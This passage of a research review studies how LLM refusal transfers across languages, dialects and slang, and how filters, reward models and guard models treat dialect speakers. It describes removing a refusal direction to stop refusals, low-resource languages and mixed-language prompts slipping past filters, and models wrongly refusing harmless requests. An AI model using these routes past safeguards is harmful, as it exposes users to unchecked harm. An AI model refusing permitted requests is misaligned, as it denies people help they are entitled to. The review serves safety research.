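where h(x) is the activation for prompt x at one layer, just after the end of the user's message. They repeated this for many layers and positions, then kept the r that had the strongest effect on refusal while changing little else. This is the refusal direction.

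Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the harmful average is (5, 2) and the harmless average is (1, 2), then r is (4, 0), and the averages differ only in the first number. Removing the direction of r sets that number to zero for every prompt. Adding r to the harmless average gives the harmful average.

Arditi and colleagues removed and added the direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusal. But the experiment doesn't show what normally activates the direction, or that the direction represents harm rather than the decision to refuse.

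*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals of tasks beyond the model's abilities, and found a separate refusal direction for each. Adding any of these directions had a similar effect on how much the model refused, apparently because the directions share a core of internal features.

### How far the direction transfers between languages

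In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a refusal direction calculated in one language works in others. They translated harmful and harmless prompts from English into 13 languages. Removing the English direction raised compliance in all of them. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction also raised compliance, typically to around 90% or more in languages where the model normally refused. Adding the English direction to Gemma 2 9B reduced compliance to zero in most languages, and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba.

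The directions were also nearly parallel, but Wang and colleagues calculated each one after leaving out harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse. The result shows that refusals in different languages look alike inside the model, but not that harmful prompts reliably trigger them.

To explain why models still refuse less in some languages, the researchers measured how cleanly the activations for harmful prompts separated from those for harmless ones. Separation was best in English in all three models they compared. In Gemma, the ranking of five languages by separation exactly matched their ranking by compliance. But in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, Yoruba had the second-best separation of the five and by far the highest compliance. Poor separation may contribute to failures, but this measure doesn't reliably predict them.

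Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in that study. In October 2026, *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language spoken in Russia) and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows compliance after removing each direction, with the original rates in the first row.

| Direction removed | English prompts | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
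|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 25% | 88% | 92% |
| English | 100% | 100% | 98% | 99% |
| Belarusian | 93% | 96% | 90% | 97% |
| Bashkir | 6% | 44% | 72% | 85% |
| Tajik | 33% | 72% | 89% | 92% |

Compliance in Bashkir and Tajik was already so high that it could hardly rise. The study therefore also reports the change as a share of the largest possible increase:

relative effect = (compliance after − compliance before) / (1 − compliance before)

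By this measure, removing the English direction had about 81% of its maximum effect in Bashkir, though the rate rose by only 10 points. Removing the Bashkir direction had almost no effect in English and lowered compliance in Bashkir.

Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance with Belarusian prompts from 25% to 72%, which is 63% of the largest possible increase. The study's conclusion that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any of the languages is therefore too strong for Tajik. How much a direction's effect transferred depended on both the language it came from and the language of the prompts.

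The result may also depend on which layer researchers examine. At the layer used for the experiment, the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular, but they were more alike in later layers. The Tajik direction was closest to the English one in earlier layers. So a weak result at one layer doesn't rule out a shared signal at another. The study covers only one model, and someone who knew related languages, rather than native speakers, checked its machine translations.

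### A refusal signal that stays off

Adding the English direction reduced compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. This is good evidence that the model has a refusal signal that ordinary prompts in these languages seldom trigger. But adding the direction also makes models refuse harmless requests, so the result doesn't show that the model had recognised the harm.

*Minionese* offers some evidence on whether models recognise harmful prompts. Ifebi and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure and length, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on style. In Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili, probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well, even where the models complied with most harmful requests. In Yoruba and Zulu, the probes performed close to chance in the later layers, so a model may not recognise the harm in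 those languages at all.

Ifebi and colleagues describe refusal in the first group of languages as "intact but untriggered". In their account, a model refuses when

r · h(x) > τ

where r · h(x) measures how far the activation lies along the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and τ is a threshold. In the two-number example, suppose that the model refuses when the first number is above 3. A harmful request in unfamiliar wording might produce 2.5. That is well above the harmless average of 1, so a probe could detect the harm, but the model would still answer.

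The experiments show that information about harm can be present when a model complies, and that moving the model's activations along the refusal direction makes it refuse more. They do not show that the model would use this information to refuse if the signal were stronger, because a probe can find information that plays no part in the model's decision. A better test would strengthen only the harm signal and check that the model then refused harmful requests but still answered harmless ones.

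The account is even less certain for respelled text. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that writing a language in Latin letters destroys the signal for harm before it can trigger refusal, but they report internal measurements only for ordinary translations. Aswal and Jaiswal's probes suggest instead that the signal survives until layer 17 in mixed Hindi and English. None of these experiments used English slang, so it is unknown how strongly a harmful request in slang activates the refusal direction.

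### Features for informal language

Models also represent informality itself. To find out how, researchers can again use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that writes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large collection:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is zero or positive and shows how active that feature is. The term b is a constant. Training keeps most f values at zero for any one token. A feature is useful if it tends to be active in similar situations, such as when a word is slang.

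Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe?*, applied autoencoders with 131,072 features to Gemma 2 9B. They collected English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word had either a literal or a slang meaning, as "fire" does in "the fire spread" and "this song is fire". For each feature, they calculated

difference = share of slang uses in which it is active − share of literal uses in which it is active

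and took the top 100 features in each language. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten at layer 20. When the researchers shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the average overlap was less than one feature and the largest was seven. The model therefore has a small shared group of informal features, rather than a single one, alongside about 210 at each layer that were on only one language's list.

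Kialy and colleagues tested whether the group affects behaviour by strengthening or weakening it while the model completed harmless sentences. Strengthening it made the completions less formal in all three languages and in six others not used to choose the features, including Japanese and Amharic. In those six, the average formality score fell from 0.55 to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores came from another model and agreed only moderately with human ratings.

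Some of the features may respond to emotion or subject as well as informality. For example, calling a song "fire" is praise, while a mention of a literal fire is usually negative. Kialy and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have separated style from meaning.

They mention harmful intent hidden by casual phrasing as a reason for the research, but they don't report testing refusal. They also changed the activations only while the model was writing, so the experiment shows that the features influence how casually a model writes but doesn't show whether they affect how it treats a casual request.

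*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026) doesn't fill the gap, because it examines the wording of refusals rather than requests. Khindkar and Povarova added a refusal direction at layer 20 of the same model while it was declining to reveal its instructions. The model still refused most of the time, but words about harm and safety became about four times as frequent. The experiment used only ten prompts.

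Both studies examined layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, so researchers could easily compare the informal features with the refusal direction. If strengthening the features moved activations away from that direction, informality might weaken refusal. But even features perpendicular to the refusal direction can affect refusal in later layers, so researchers would also need to change the informal features while the model processes harmful and harmless requests in standard English, and check which requests it refuses.

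## How filters and reward models treat dialect speakers

Developers filter the pretraining text, use other models to score replies during training, and use classifiers to check messages in the finished product. Each of these steps can miss harm written in a dialect or mistake ordinary dialect for harm. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, researchers usually measure the two errors separately, although both can arise when a system judges a message by its wording rather than by what the writer is doing with it.

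### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers remove web text that looks offensive, badly written or foreign before they train a model on the rest. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier built from tweets to look for African American English in 12 large collections of training text. It was the most likely label for 0.007% to 0.18% of documents, depending on the collection. In FineWeb-Edu, which is limited to educational text, the share was 0.0009%.

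The true shares may be lower still. Three native speakers read a sample of the documents the classifier had picked out of C4, a widely used collection. They found features of the dialect in fewer than half, and in only 23% of those the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. But the count leaves out documents that are mostly in standard English and contain some dialect. Many speakers of the dialect also write in standard English, so its share of web text would probably be small even without filtering.

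Filtering reduces the share of dialect text in training data. One version of C4 leaves out every document that contains a word on a block list. Deas and colleagues found that this removed about 8% of all documents but 37% of those labelled as African American English. They also ran 16 newer filters on equal numbers of dialect and standard texts, and 13 gave the dialect texts lower average scores, which makes removal more likely. Average scores don't show how many documents each filter would remove in practice.

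The block list also worked partly as intended, removing many texts that the native speakers considered inappropriate for a model to write. These speakers judged 51% of the remaining texts with dialect features unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some were advertisements in which companies imitated the dialect.

Dolma contains 2.5 billion documents, so even 0.12% of it is about 3 million documents, which may be enough for a model to learn to understand the dialect fairly well.

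### Scoring replies during training

In one common form of preference training, developers train a reward model, which scores replies by how much people would like them. They then train the chat model to write replies that score highly. If the reward model misjudges replies in a dialect, the chat model may learn to refuse at the wrong times.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one reply that people were supposed to prefer and one that they were supposed to reject. A reward model is right about a pair if

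score(prompt, preferred reply) > score(prompt, rejected reply)

The researchers then used fixed rules to convert the prompts and replies into African American English, and scored them again. All 17 reward models were less accurate on the converted text. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Some of the errors concerned refusal. Given a request for the PIN of a partner's phone, one reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English but a reply containing a PIN higher in dialect. Another made the opposite error on a question about where to have a sick dog put down, scoring a sympathetic answer higher in standard English and a refusal higher in dialect. Mire and colleagues picked these cases as illustrations, and the 4-point average doesn't show which kind of error is more common.

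Part of the effect may come from the conversion. Its grammar rules come from *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which turned linguists' descriptions of the dialect into a program. One rule changes "We are better than before" to "We better than before". Speakers of the dialect accepted the results of each rule they checked at least 91% of the time, but the program puts far more dialect features into a text than most people would use.

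All 17 reward models scored the converted replies lower than the standard ones, but results were mixed for text written by people. On 2,365 pairs of dialect texts and human translations into standard English, six models scored the standard English higher, nine scored the dialect higher, and two showed no clear difference. This test has a weakness too, because most of the texts were tweets without a prompt, which reward models don't normally score.

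The accuracy test also used replies in dialect, although chat models usually answer in standard English. All of the reward models encourage standard English by scoring standard replies to dialect prompts higher than dialect replies. Many users may not mind. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which speakers of African American English found a chatbot that used the dialect less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

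### Bias and lost usefulness in the finished model

In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models make "covertly racist decisions" about people based on their dialect. The bias is covert because the models react to how someone writes, even when race is never mentioned. Mire and colleagues cite this work as a reason to think that preference training can hide racial bias from pretraining without removing it. A negative judgement of a speaker need not lead to more refusals, though. When Haq and Saldías tested Gemma, it refused harmless requests about as often in African American English as in plain standard English.

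Safety training can make a model less useful even when the model doesn't refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) tested whether this loss of usefulness differs between languages by comparing four open models with copies that lacked the refusal direction. Each model and its copy answered 300 harmless but dangerous-looking prompts in English and translated into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. GPT-5 mini then judged which of the two replies was more helpful.

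safety cost = share of comparisons won by the copy without the refusal direction

The table gives the averages, some of them calculated from the published figures for single languages.

| Model | Safety cost, English | Safety cost, other five languages | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
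| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety training consistently reduces helpfulness more for people who write in languages other than English, but this is true of only two of the four models. A score of 50% means that the judge found both versions equally helpful. Gemma and Qwen2.5 scored below 50% in every language, so their safety-trained versions were usually more helpful, though this advantage was smaller outside English. Removing the refusal direction may have damaged the copies in other ways, which would make the loss of helpfulness from safety training look smaller than it is.

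On the hardest third of the prompts, Gemma wrongly refused 22% in English and 33% to 53% in the other languages. On ordinary requests that don't look dangerous, the gap in safety cost fell to 6 points for Gemma and disappeared for Qwen2.5. So most of the extra safety cost came from prompts that resemble harmful ones.

Yoon and colleagues say that Qwen3's safety training has smaller drawbacks outside English because it fails to take effect there. Their own figures give this explanation little support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe replies to 6.7% of harmful prompts in English and to an average of 7.0% in the other five languages.

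The study covers no dialects. If risky-looking wording causes most of the negative effects, speakers whose ordinary vocabulary resembles threats or insults could be affected too, but someone would have to measure whether they are.

### Toxicity classifiers

Social media platforms use toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues traced a bias in such classifiers to their training data. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* recounts that toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets correlated with features of African American English, and that classifiers trained on these datasets learned the association. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect "offensive" as other tweets. Human labellers used that label less often when the researchers told them a tweet's probable dialect, so some of the bias came from people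 misjudging what they read.

Grammar can also mislead a classifier. In "I divorced his ass", an example from Ziems and colleagues, "his ass" means "him", but a profanity filter may flag the sentence. The speakers who helped with the project found this construction sensitive because outsiders have often mistaken it for obscenity, and the researchers left it out of the checks. Mire and colleagues used only the rules that speakers had checked, so their work on reward models does not cover the construction.

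Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, repeated the comparison on toxic-bert, an older classifier that is still widely used. The average toxicity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 for 10,000 tweets in African American English and 0.15 for 10,000 in standard English. The median for the dialect tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority with high scores must have raised the average. The classifier flagged more of the dialect tweets at every threshold Ghimire chose between 0 and 1.

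Ghimire counts every flag as a false alarm, assuming that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, but nobody had checked them. The two sets also contained different tweets, so differences in subject or in the amount of swearing could explain part of the gap. Ghimire did not test toxic-bert's recommended successor, which may behave differently.

### Guard models in Singapore

Guard models do a similar job for chatbots. Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, tested 13 moderation systems, including several guard models, on RabakBench, a set of 1,341 messages in Singlish with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. About 77% of the messages are harmful. The scores combine both kinds of error:

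F1 = 2 × harmful flagged / (2 × harmful flagged + harmless flagged + harmful missed)

A perfect system scores 100%. The table shows six of the 13.

| System | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 67% | 1% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| Perspective API | 38% | 50% | 24% | 1% | 28% |
| WildGuard | 79% | 69% | 39% | 2% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 61% | 54% | 66% | 74% | 64% |
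| gpt-oss-safeguard | 82% | 87% | 82% | 77% | 82% |
| Qwen3Guard | 79% | 82% | 84% | 83% | 82% |

The choice of system matters, because a company that relied on AWS's or Perspective's system would have had almost no protection in Tamil. A score near 1% is possible only if the system missed almost all the harmful messages.

Singlish was less of a problem than the averages suggest. Chua and colleagues point out that WildGuard averaged 47% on their test, down from 86% on standard English tests. Most of that drop came from Malay and Tamil, and WildGuard scored 79% in Singlish. The test also puts five systems, including AWS's, at a disadvantage, because language models wrote 22% of the original messages specifically to fool those five.

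High scores don't mean few false alarms. With so many harmful messages in the set, a system that flagged everything would catch all the harm and score

2 × 0.77 / (2 × 0.77 + 0.23) ≈ 87%

which is higher than any of the averages. The risk of false alarms is real. "Jump down MRT track" refers to Singapore's railway, and Singaporeans commonly say it when they are frustrated. Human labellers understood this, but most of the systems flagged the phrase as self-harm.

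*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* reports a 2026 test of false alarms and missed harm in five open systems across 11 languages. It compares how well the systems and individual native speakers separate harmful messages from harmless ones that look similar. The systems did worse than the speakers in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. For one system, the same language had both the most false alarms and the most missed harm. The test also shows that measuring only false alarms can mislead. A system that can't read a language and so flags almost nothing in it will raise few false alarms, and speakers of that language may seem fairly treated when they are unprotected.

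### Prompts that mix languages

Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Going PLACES*, collected more than 26,000 cases in which image generators produced something that people in Ghana, Nigeria or India considered harmful. Many of the prompts mixed English with a local language. The researchers translated the local-language parts of these prompts into English and ran both versions through two text filters.

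| Result | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Passed in both versions | 92.97% | 74.10% |
| Flagged in English, passed when mixed | 2.13% | 5.27% |
| Passed in English, flagged when mixed | 1.57% | 4.97% |
| Flagged in both versions | 3.33% | 15.66% |

The 2.13% looks negligible because most of the prompts never triggered ShieldGemma in either version. To judge how reliable the filter is, one has to look at the prompts it did flag in English:

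2.13 / (2.13 + 3.33) ≈ 39%

ShieldGemma let through about two in five of the prompts it would have stopped in English, and Perspective API let through about one in four of those it would have stopped.

Rastogi and colleagues conclude that mixing languages can get prompts past filters, but the filters flagged only the mixed version of a prompt almost as often as only the English version. ShieldGemma flagged 5.5% of the prompts in English and 4.9% when mixed, so mixing mostly changed which prompts it flagged. One filter passed an English prompt for a man holding a rope but flagged the mixed version, which used "igiya" for "rope".

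A changed result isn't always an error, because the flag on the English version may have been a false alarm. Some results would also change after any small rewording, if the prompt's score was close to the filter's threshold. Even so, a filter this sensitive to a translated word or two is probably unreliable for people who regularly mix languages.

### When "kill" means winning a game

In game chat, "kill him" usually refers to a character on the screen. A filter that treats the phrase as a threat will interrupt normal play, while one that ignores it may miss a real threat from one child to another.

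Classifiers can learn that a rough word is often harmless. HateCheck, a set of test messages from 2021, includes harmless swearing and slurs that members of the insulted group use among themselves. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, four classifiers handled the swearing almost perfectly but recognised only about 18% to 40% of these slurs as harmless. This is probably because their training data contained plenty of harmless swearing but few harmless uses of slurs. By the same logic, a filter trained on game chat should handle "kill" better than one trained on news comments or general social media.

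Chat models sometimes misread such words too. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill a Python process" (stop a computer program). Yoon and colleagues used 100 XSTest prompts, half of which contained words with two meanings or figures of speech. The four models refused between 7% and 15% of the prompts in English. Safety training doesn't explain all of these refusals, because Llama refused 8% even without its refusal direction.

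These results are about swearing and computer jargon, so they are only indirect evidence about games. Kaushik and Hasan's count of masked Roblox messages doesn't separate correct from mistaken masking. To estimate a false-alarm rate, people who know the games would have to read a sample of masked messages and decide which were just play.

Some harmful messages contain no suspicious words. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* gives the invented example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present but a sign of grooming when an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old. A filter that is given only the message has to treat both cases the same way.

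### Choosing a threshold

Most of these classifiers give each message a score, and the operator sets the threshold for flagging it. The next table uses invented figures for 10,000 dialect messages, of which 100 contain coded harm and 9,900 are ordinary. The last column shows how the same classifier treats ordinary messages in standard English.

| Flag scores above | Coded harm caught | Ordinary dialect messages flagged | Ordinary standard messages flagged |
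|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 30 of 100 | 99 (1%) | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 55 of 100 | 396 (4%) | 1% |
| 0.3 | 80 of 100 | 1,188 (12%) | 4% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 catches 25 more harmful messages and flags 792 more ordinary ones, or about 32 for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile only if missing a harmful message is more than about 32 times as bad as flagging an ordinary one. That may be true if a flag only sends the message to a more careful second check, but it is much less likely if a flag deletes the message or suspends the account.

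If a classifier gives higher scores to all text in a dialect, the effect is the same as lowering the threshold for that dialect's speakers. This would explain why the image filter in Kim and colleagues' test flagged more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts in African American English.

The operator could set a separate threshold for each dialect. In the example, using 0.8 for the dialect and 0.5 for standard English would give both groups a false-alarm rate of 1%. But the system would catch only 30 of the 100 harmful messages in the dialect instead of 55, and many of the people those messages target may also speak the dialect. To reduce both false alarms and missed harmful messages, the developer has to improve the classifier so that its scores better separate harmful dialect messages from ordinary ones.

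## What has been tried to make refusal carry over

Developers can try to fix these failures in the chat model's training, in the wording of the request, or in the guard around the model. A fix is useful only if the model still answers harmless requests in the same variety, so any increase in wrongful refusals matters as much as the increase in correct ones.

### More varied safety data

The most direct fix is to add the missing kind of language to safety training. Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025), in *Safe at the Margins*, did this for Singlish with SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 8B adapted to South-East Asian languages. They used 21 templates to turn posts from Singaporean forums into prompts, and had GPT-4o write refusals for the toxic ones, using a list of harmful Singlish terms. They tested the model on 12,500 harmful and 12,500 harmless prompts from the same collection.

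| Training | Refusal of harmful prompts | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.3% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 98.5% | 1.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training on harmful and harmless prompts | 99.6% | 1.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then the same preference training on harmful prompts only | 99.3% | 30.6% |
| Direct preference optimisation alone, harmful prompts only | 92.7% | 69.4% |

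A model can evidently learn to refuse in an English-based variety with little downside, but only if its training also includes harmless prompts in that variety. Direct preference optimisation needs pairs of replies, which only the harmful prompts had. The other preference method in the table can learn from a single reply labelled good or bad, so it could also use the harmless prompts.

The test prompts came from the same forums and templates as the training data, so the results don't show how the model would handle newer Singlish. The results also concern toxic speech rather than dangerous instructions. Lim and colleagues report that toxicity fell by 99%, but by their own classifier it fell from 50.5% to 8.7%, an 83% reduction. Nearly all the replies still flagged as toxic were refusals, which may have been flagged because they repeated offensive words from the prompt.

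*Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) examined how much data quality and quantity matter in Hausa, a major West African language. The researchers machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples, and human editors corrected 3,000 of them. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5 7B on either the corrected examples alone or all 10,000.

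The automated judge scored every version of the model as refusing all 500 harmful test prompts, even the version with no extra training. But that version's published replies are mostly incoherent, and the judge counted these as safe. The study therefore can't show whether training improved refusal, only how it affected fluency and wrongful refusals.

| Training | Wrongful refusals | Fluency of refusals, from 0 to 1 |
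|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning, 3,000 corrected examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning, all 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| Preference training added, 3,000 corrected examples | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| Preference training added, all 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.04 |

Adding 7,000 noisy, uncorrected examples to the fine-tuning data reduced wrongful refusals and made refusals more fluent. This doesn't show that quantity matters more than quality. To show that, researchers would need to compare models trained on equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected examples.

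Lemofouet and colleagues credit preference training with teaching the model when to refuse. However, the models that received it scored almost the same as the untrained model on every measure and gave similarly incoherent replies, so preference training may only have undone the fine-tuning. The wrongful-refusal figures are also doubtful. Any reply that isn't a refusal should earn at least half a point for helpfulness. The untrained model's wrongful-refusal rate was 9.6%, so it should have scored at least 45% for helpfulness, but it scored 26%.

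A developer can also accidentally weaken refusal when training a model to write in a new style. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) first tested 36 models on 2,134 harmful requests, with and without the words that set the style of the answer. A harmless equivalent would be comparing "create a list of healthy snacks" with "healthy snacks". Of the models, 32 complied more often when the style words were included. This may be partly because a bare topic doesn't clearly ask for anything.

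They then fine-tuned models on 10,000 harmless examples in one style. Their fix, SafeStyle, adds 50 refusal examples in the same style. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests. The last row is for a mixed collection of about 15,000 real instructions.

| Fine-tuning data | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | SafeStyle |
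|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Legal documents | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Shakespearean English | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Mixed instructions | +41.6 | −3.7 | −4.5 |

Matching the style made a large difference when the model had trained on one style and almost none when it had trained on many, so a company that fine-tunes a chatbot on youth slang should probably include some refusals in that slang. The main results measure general helpfulness rather than wrongful refusals, so it is unclear how often the model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous.

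Fifty matched examples gave protection in a style the researchers had chosen in advance, but when Long and colleagues trained on seven respelling formats, the protection on an eighth was limited. Copying refusals from a stronger model may not solve the problem either. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini, which made them less safe (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*).

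### Restating the request in standard language

A developer can have a model rewrite each request in standard English and then check the rewritten version, instead of training a model to refuse in every variety. Refusal then needs to work only in the variety that safety training covers best.

Rastogi and colleagues' comparison of image prompts is a partial test of this idea. Translating mixed-language prompts into English hardly changed how many the filters flagged.

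Rewriting can also remove the harm that the check is supposed to find. Lemofouet and colleagues' editors had to restore harmful meanings that machine translation had softened. New slang is likely to cause more trouble, since a model that hasn't learned a word's new sense will probably use the everyday one. A rewrite could also make harmless text look harmful, for instance if it keeps "kill him" from a game chat but leaves out the game.

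If the chat model answers the rewritten request, a user whose harmful request was misread gets a harmless and probably useless reply. If it answers the original, a misreading may mean that the check approved a different request from the one the model receives.

Suppose that a model fails to refuse 2% of harmful requests in standard English and 15% of those in slang, as in the earlier invented example. Suppose also that the rewrite is accurate 90% of the time and otherwise makes the request look harmless. If the check replaces the model's own refusal, the share of harmful requests that get through is

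0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 100% = 11.8%

If the model can still refuse the original request, the share is at most

0.90 × 2% + 0.10 × 15% = 3.3%

Rewriting is therefore much safer as an additional check than as a replacement for the model's own refusal.

### Reasoning about a written policy

A reasoning model works through a request before it replies, so it can restate and judge the request in one process. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company trained its o-series models to do this. OpenAI gave a model the relevant safety policy with each prompt and collected its reasoning and replies. It then removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on the results, so that the model learned to recall the rules itself. Finally, it applied reinforcement learning, using a reward model with access to the policy.

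In one of OpenAI's examples, o1 decodes a request written in a simple cipher, restates it in plain English, compares it with the policy and refuses. The company reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones, and that the training carried over well to unfamiliar situations. But reasoning doesn't guarantee refusal, as o1's results on past-tense requests and GPT-5.5's results on slang showed.

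*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, a 2026 follow-up, notes that a developer could instead include the whole policy in every prompt. This makes replies slower, and the model may still overlook the rule that applies. The paper also traces some of the unsafe behaviour that remains after the training back to the base model.

A model can also identify a risk in its reasoning and still give a harmful reply. *ACTR* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Qwen3 8B and Gemma 4 12B, which often reason in English even when the user writes in another language. The researchers took harmful requests in six languages and replaced each model's reasoning about them with its reasoning about the English versions. Average compliance barely changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma. Restating a request in English may therefore help little if the model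 doesn't use the restatement when it writes the reply.

This mismatch explains only some of the failures. In Nepali, Qwen complied with 27.6% of requests, but it reasoned safely before a harmful reply in only 6.7% of cases. Its reasoning was therefore unsafe in about three quarters of its failures. In Bengali, however, Gemma reasoned safely before about 60% of its harmful replies. Slang may cause less of a mismatch, because the reasoning and the reply can both be in standard English.

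To repair the mismatch, Zhang, Yu and colleagues rewarded the models for replies that agreed with their reasoning about whether to help. They changed only a small set of parameters that seemed to matter more when the model reasoned first. In four languages not used in this training, average compliance fell from 23.5% to 1.3% for Qwen and from 9.4% to 5.6% for Gemma.

Wrongful refusals on XSTest, which is in English, rose from 4.4% to 6.4% for Qwen and stayed at 4.8% for Gemma. Training the same number of randomly chosen parameters instead reduced compliance almost as much, but raised wrongful refusals to 52% for Qwen and 47% for Gemma.

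The method rewards agreement between the reasoning and the reply, even when both are unsafe. It therefore depends on the model recognising harm in its reasoning, which the model may fail to do with unfamiliar slang. A small experiment in BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* also suggests that the language of the reasoning can matter during training. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, translating the prompts in the safety data wasn't enough, and the reasoning had to be translated too.

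### Multilingual guards and self-checks

A guard trained on many languages can stop harmful exchanges without any change to the chat model. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* compares three such guards on hateful messages without slurs and harmless messages that resemble hate speech. Each guard's score below is the chance that it rates a random hateful message as more harmful than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 0.5. The last column shows the average accuracy of individual native speakers on the two kinds of message.

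| Language | Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | PolyGuard, 7 billion | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dutch | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guards did much better in English and Dutch but barely better than chance in Arabic and in Hindi typed in Latin letters. PolyGuard's training covered both languages, yet in Hindi it flagged 57% of the harmless messages and missed 40% of the hateful ones. Training a guard on a language doesn't ensure that it can judge the way people type it, although the poor results in Arabic script show that spelling isn't the only problem. Developers built these guards to check chatbot requests rather than hate speech, so they may do better at their intended task.

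Reasoning may help guards too. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) compares a small guard trained to reason with one that had only ordinary fine-tuning. Judging by the published scores, reasoning raised the number of harmful prompts caught from 53 to 81 out of 100 in Bengali and from 67 to 81 in Hindi. It made no difference in English and lowered the number in Chinese from 92 to 86. The test contained only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would have had a perfect score.

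*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested two defences on six models in ten languages. One was a prompt encouraging the model to check the safety of its own reply. The table gives compliance with 200 plainly worded harmful requests before and after adding this prompt. The "after" figures are calculated from the published percentage changes.

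| Model | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.0% → 0% | 5.5% → 0.5% | 4.0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.0% → 0% | 6.0% → 0.5% | 2.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5% → 6.5% | 33.0% → 17.0% | 49.5% → 34.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% → 27.5% | 17.0% → 3.0% | 47.5% → 36.0% |

Self-checking worked best in the models that already refused most often. It more than doubled Qwen's compliance in English, perhaps because Qwen followed the extra instructions poorly. Some of the decreases in compliance may not reflect better refusal, because the rates exclude replies the judge considered invalid. The test used only harmful requests, so it doesn't measure wrongful refusals.

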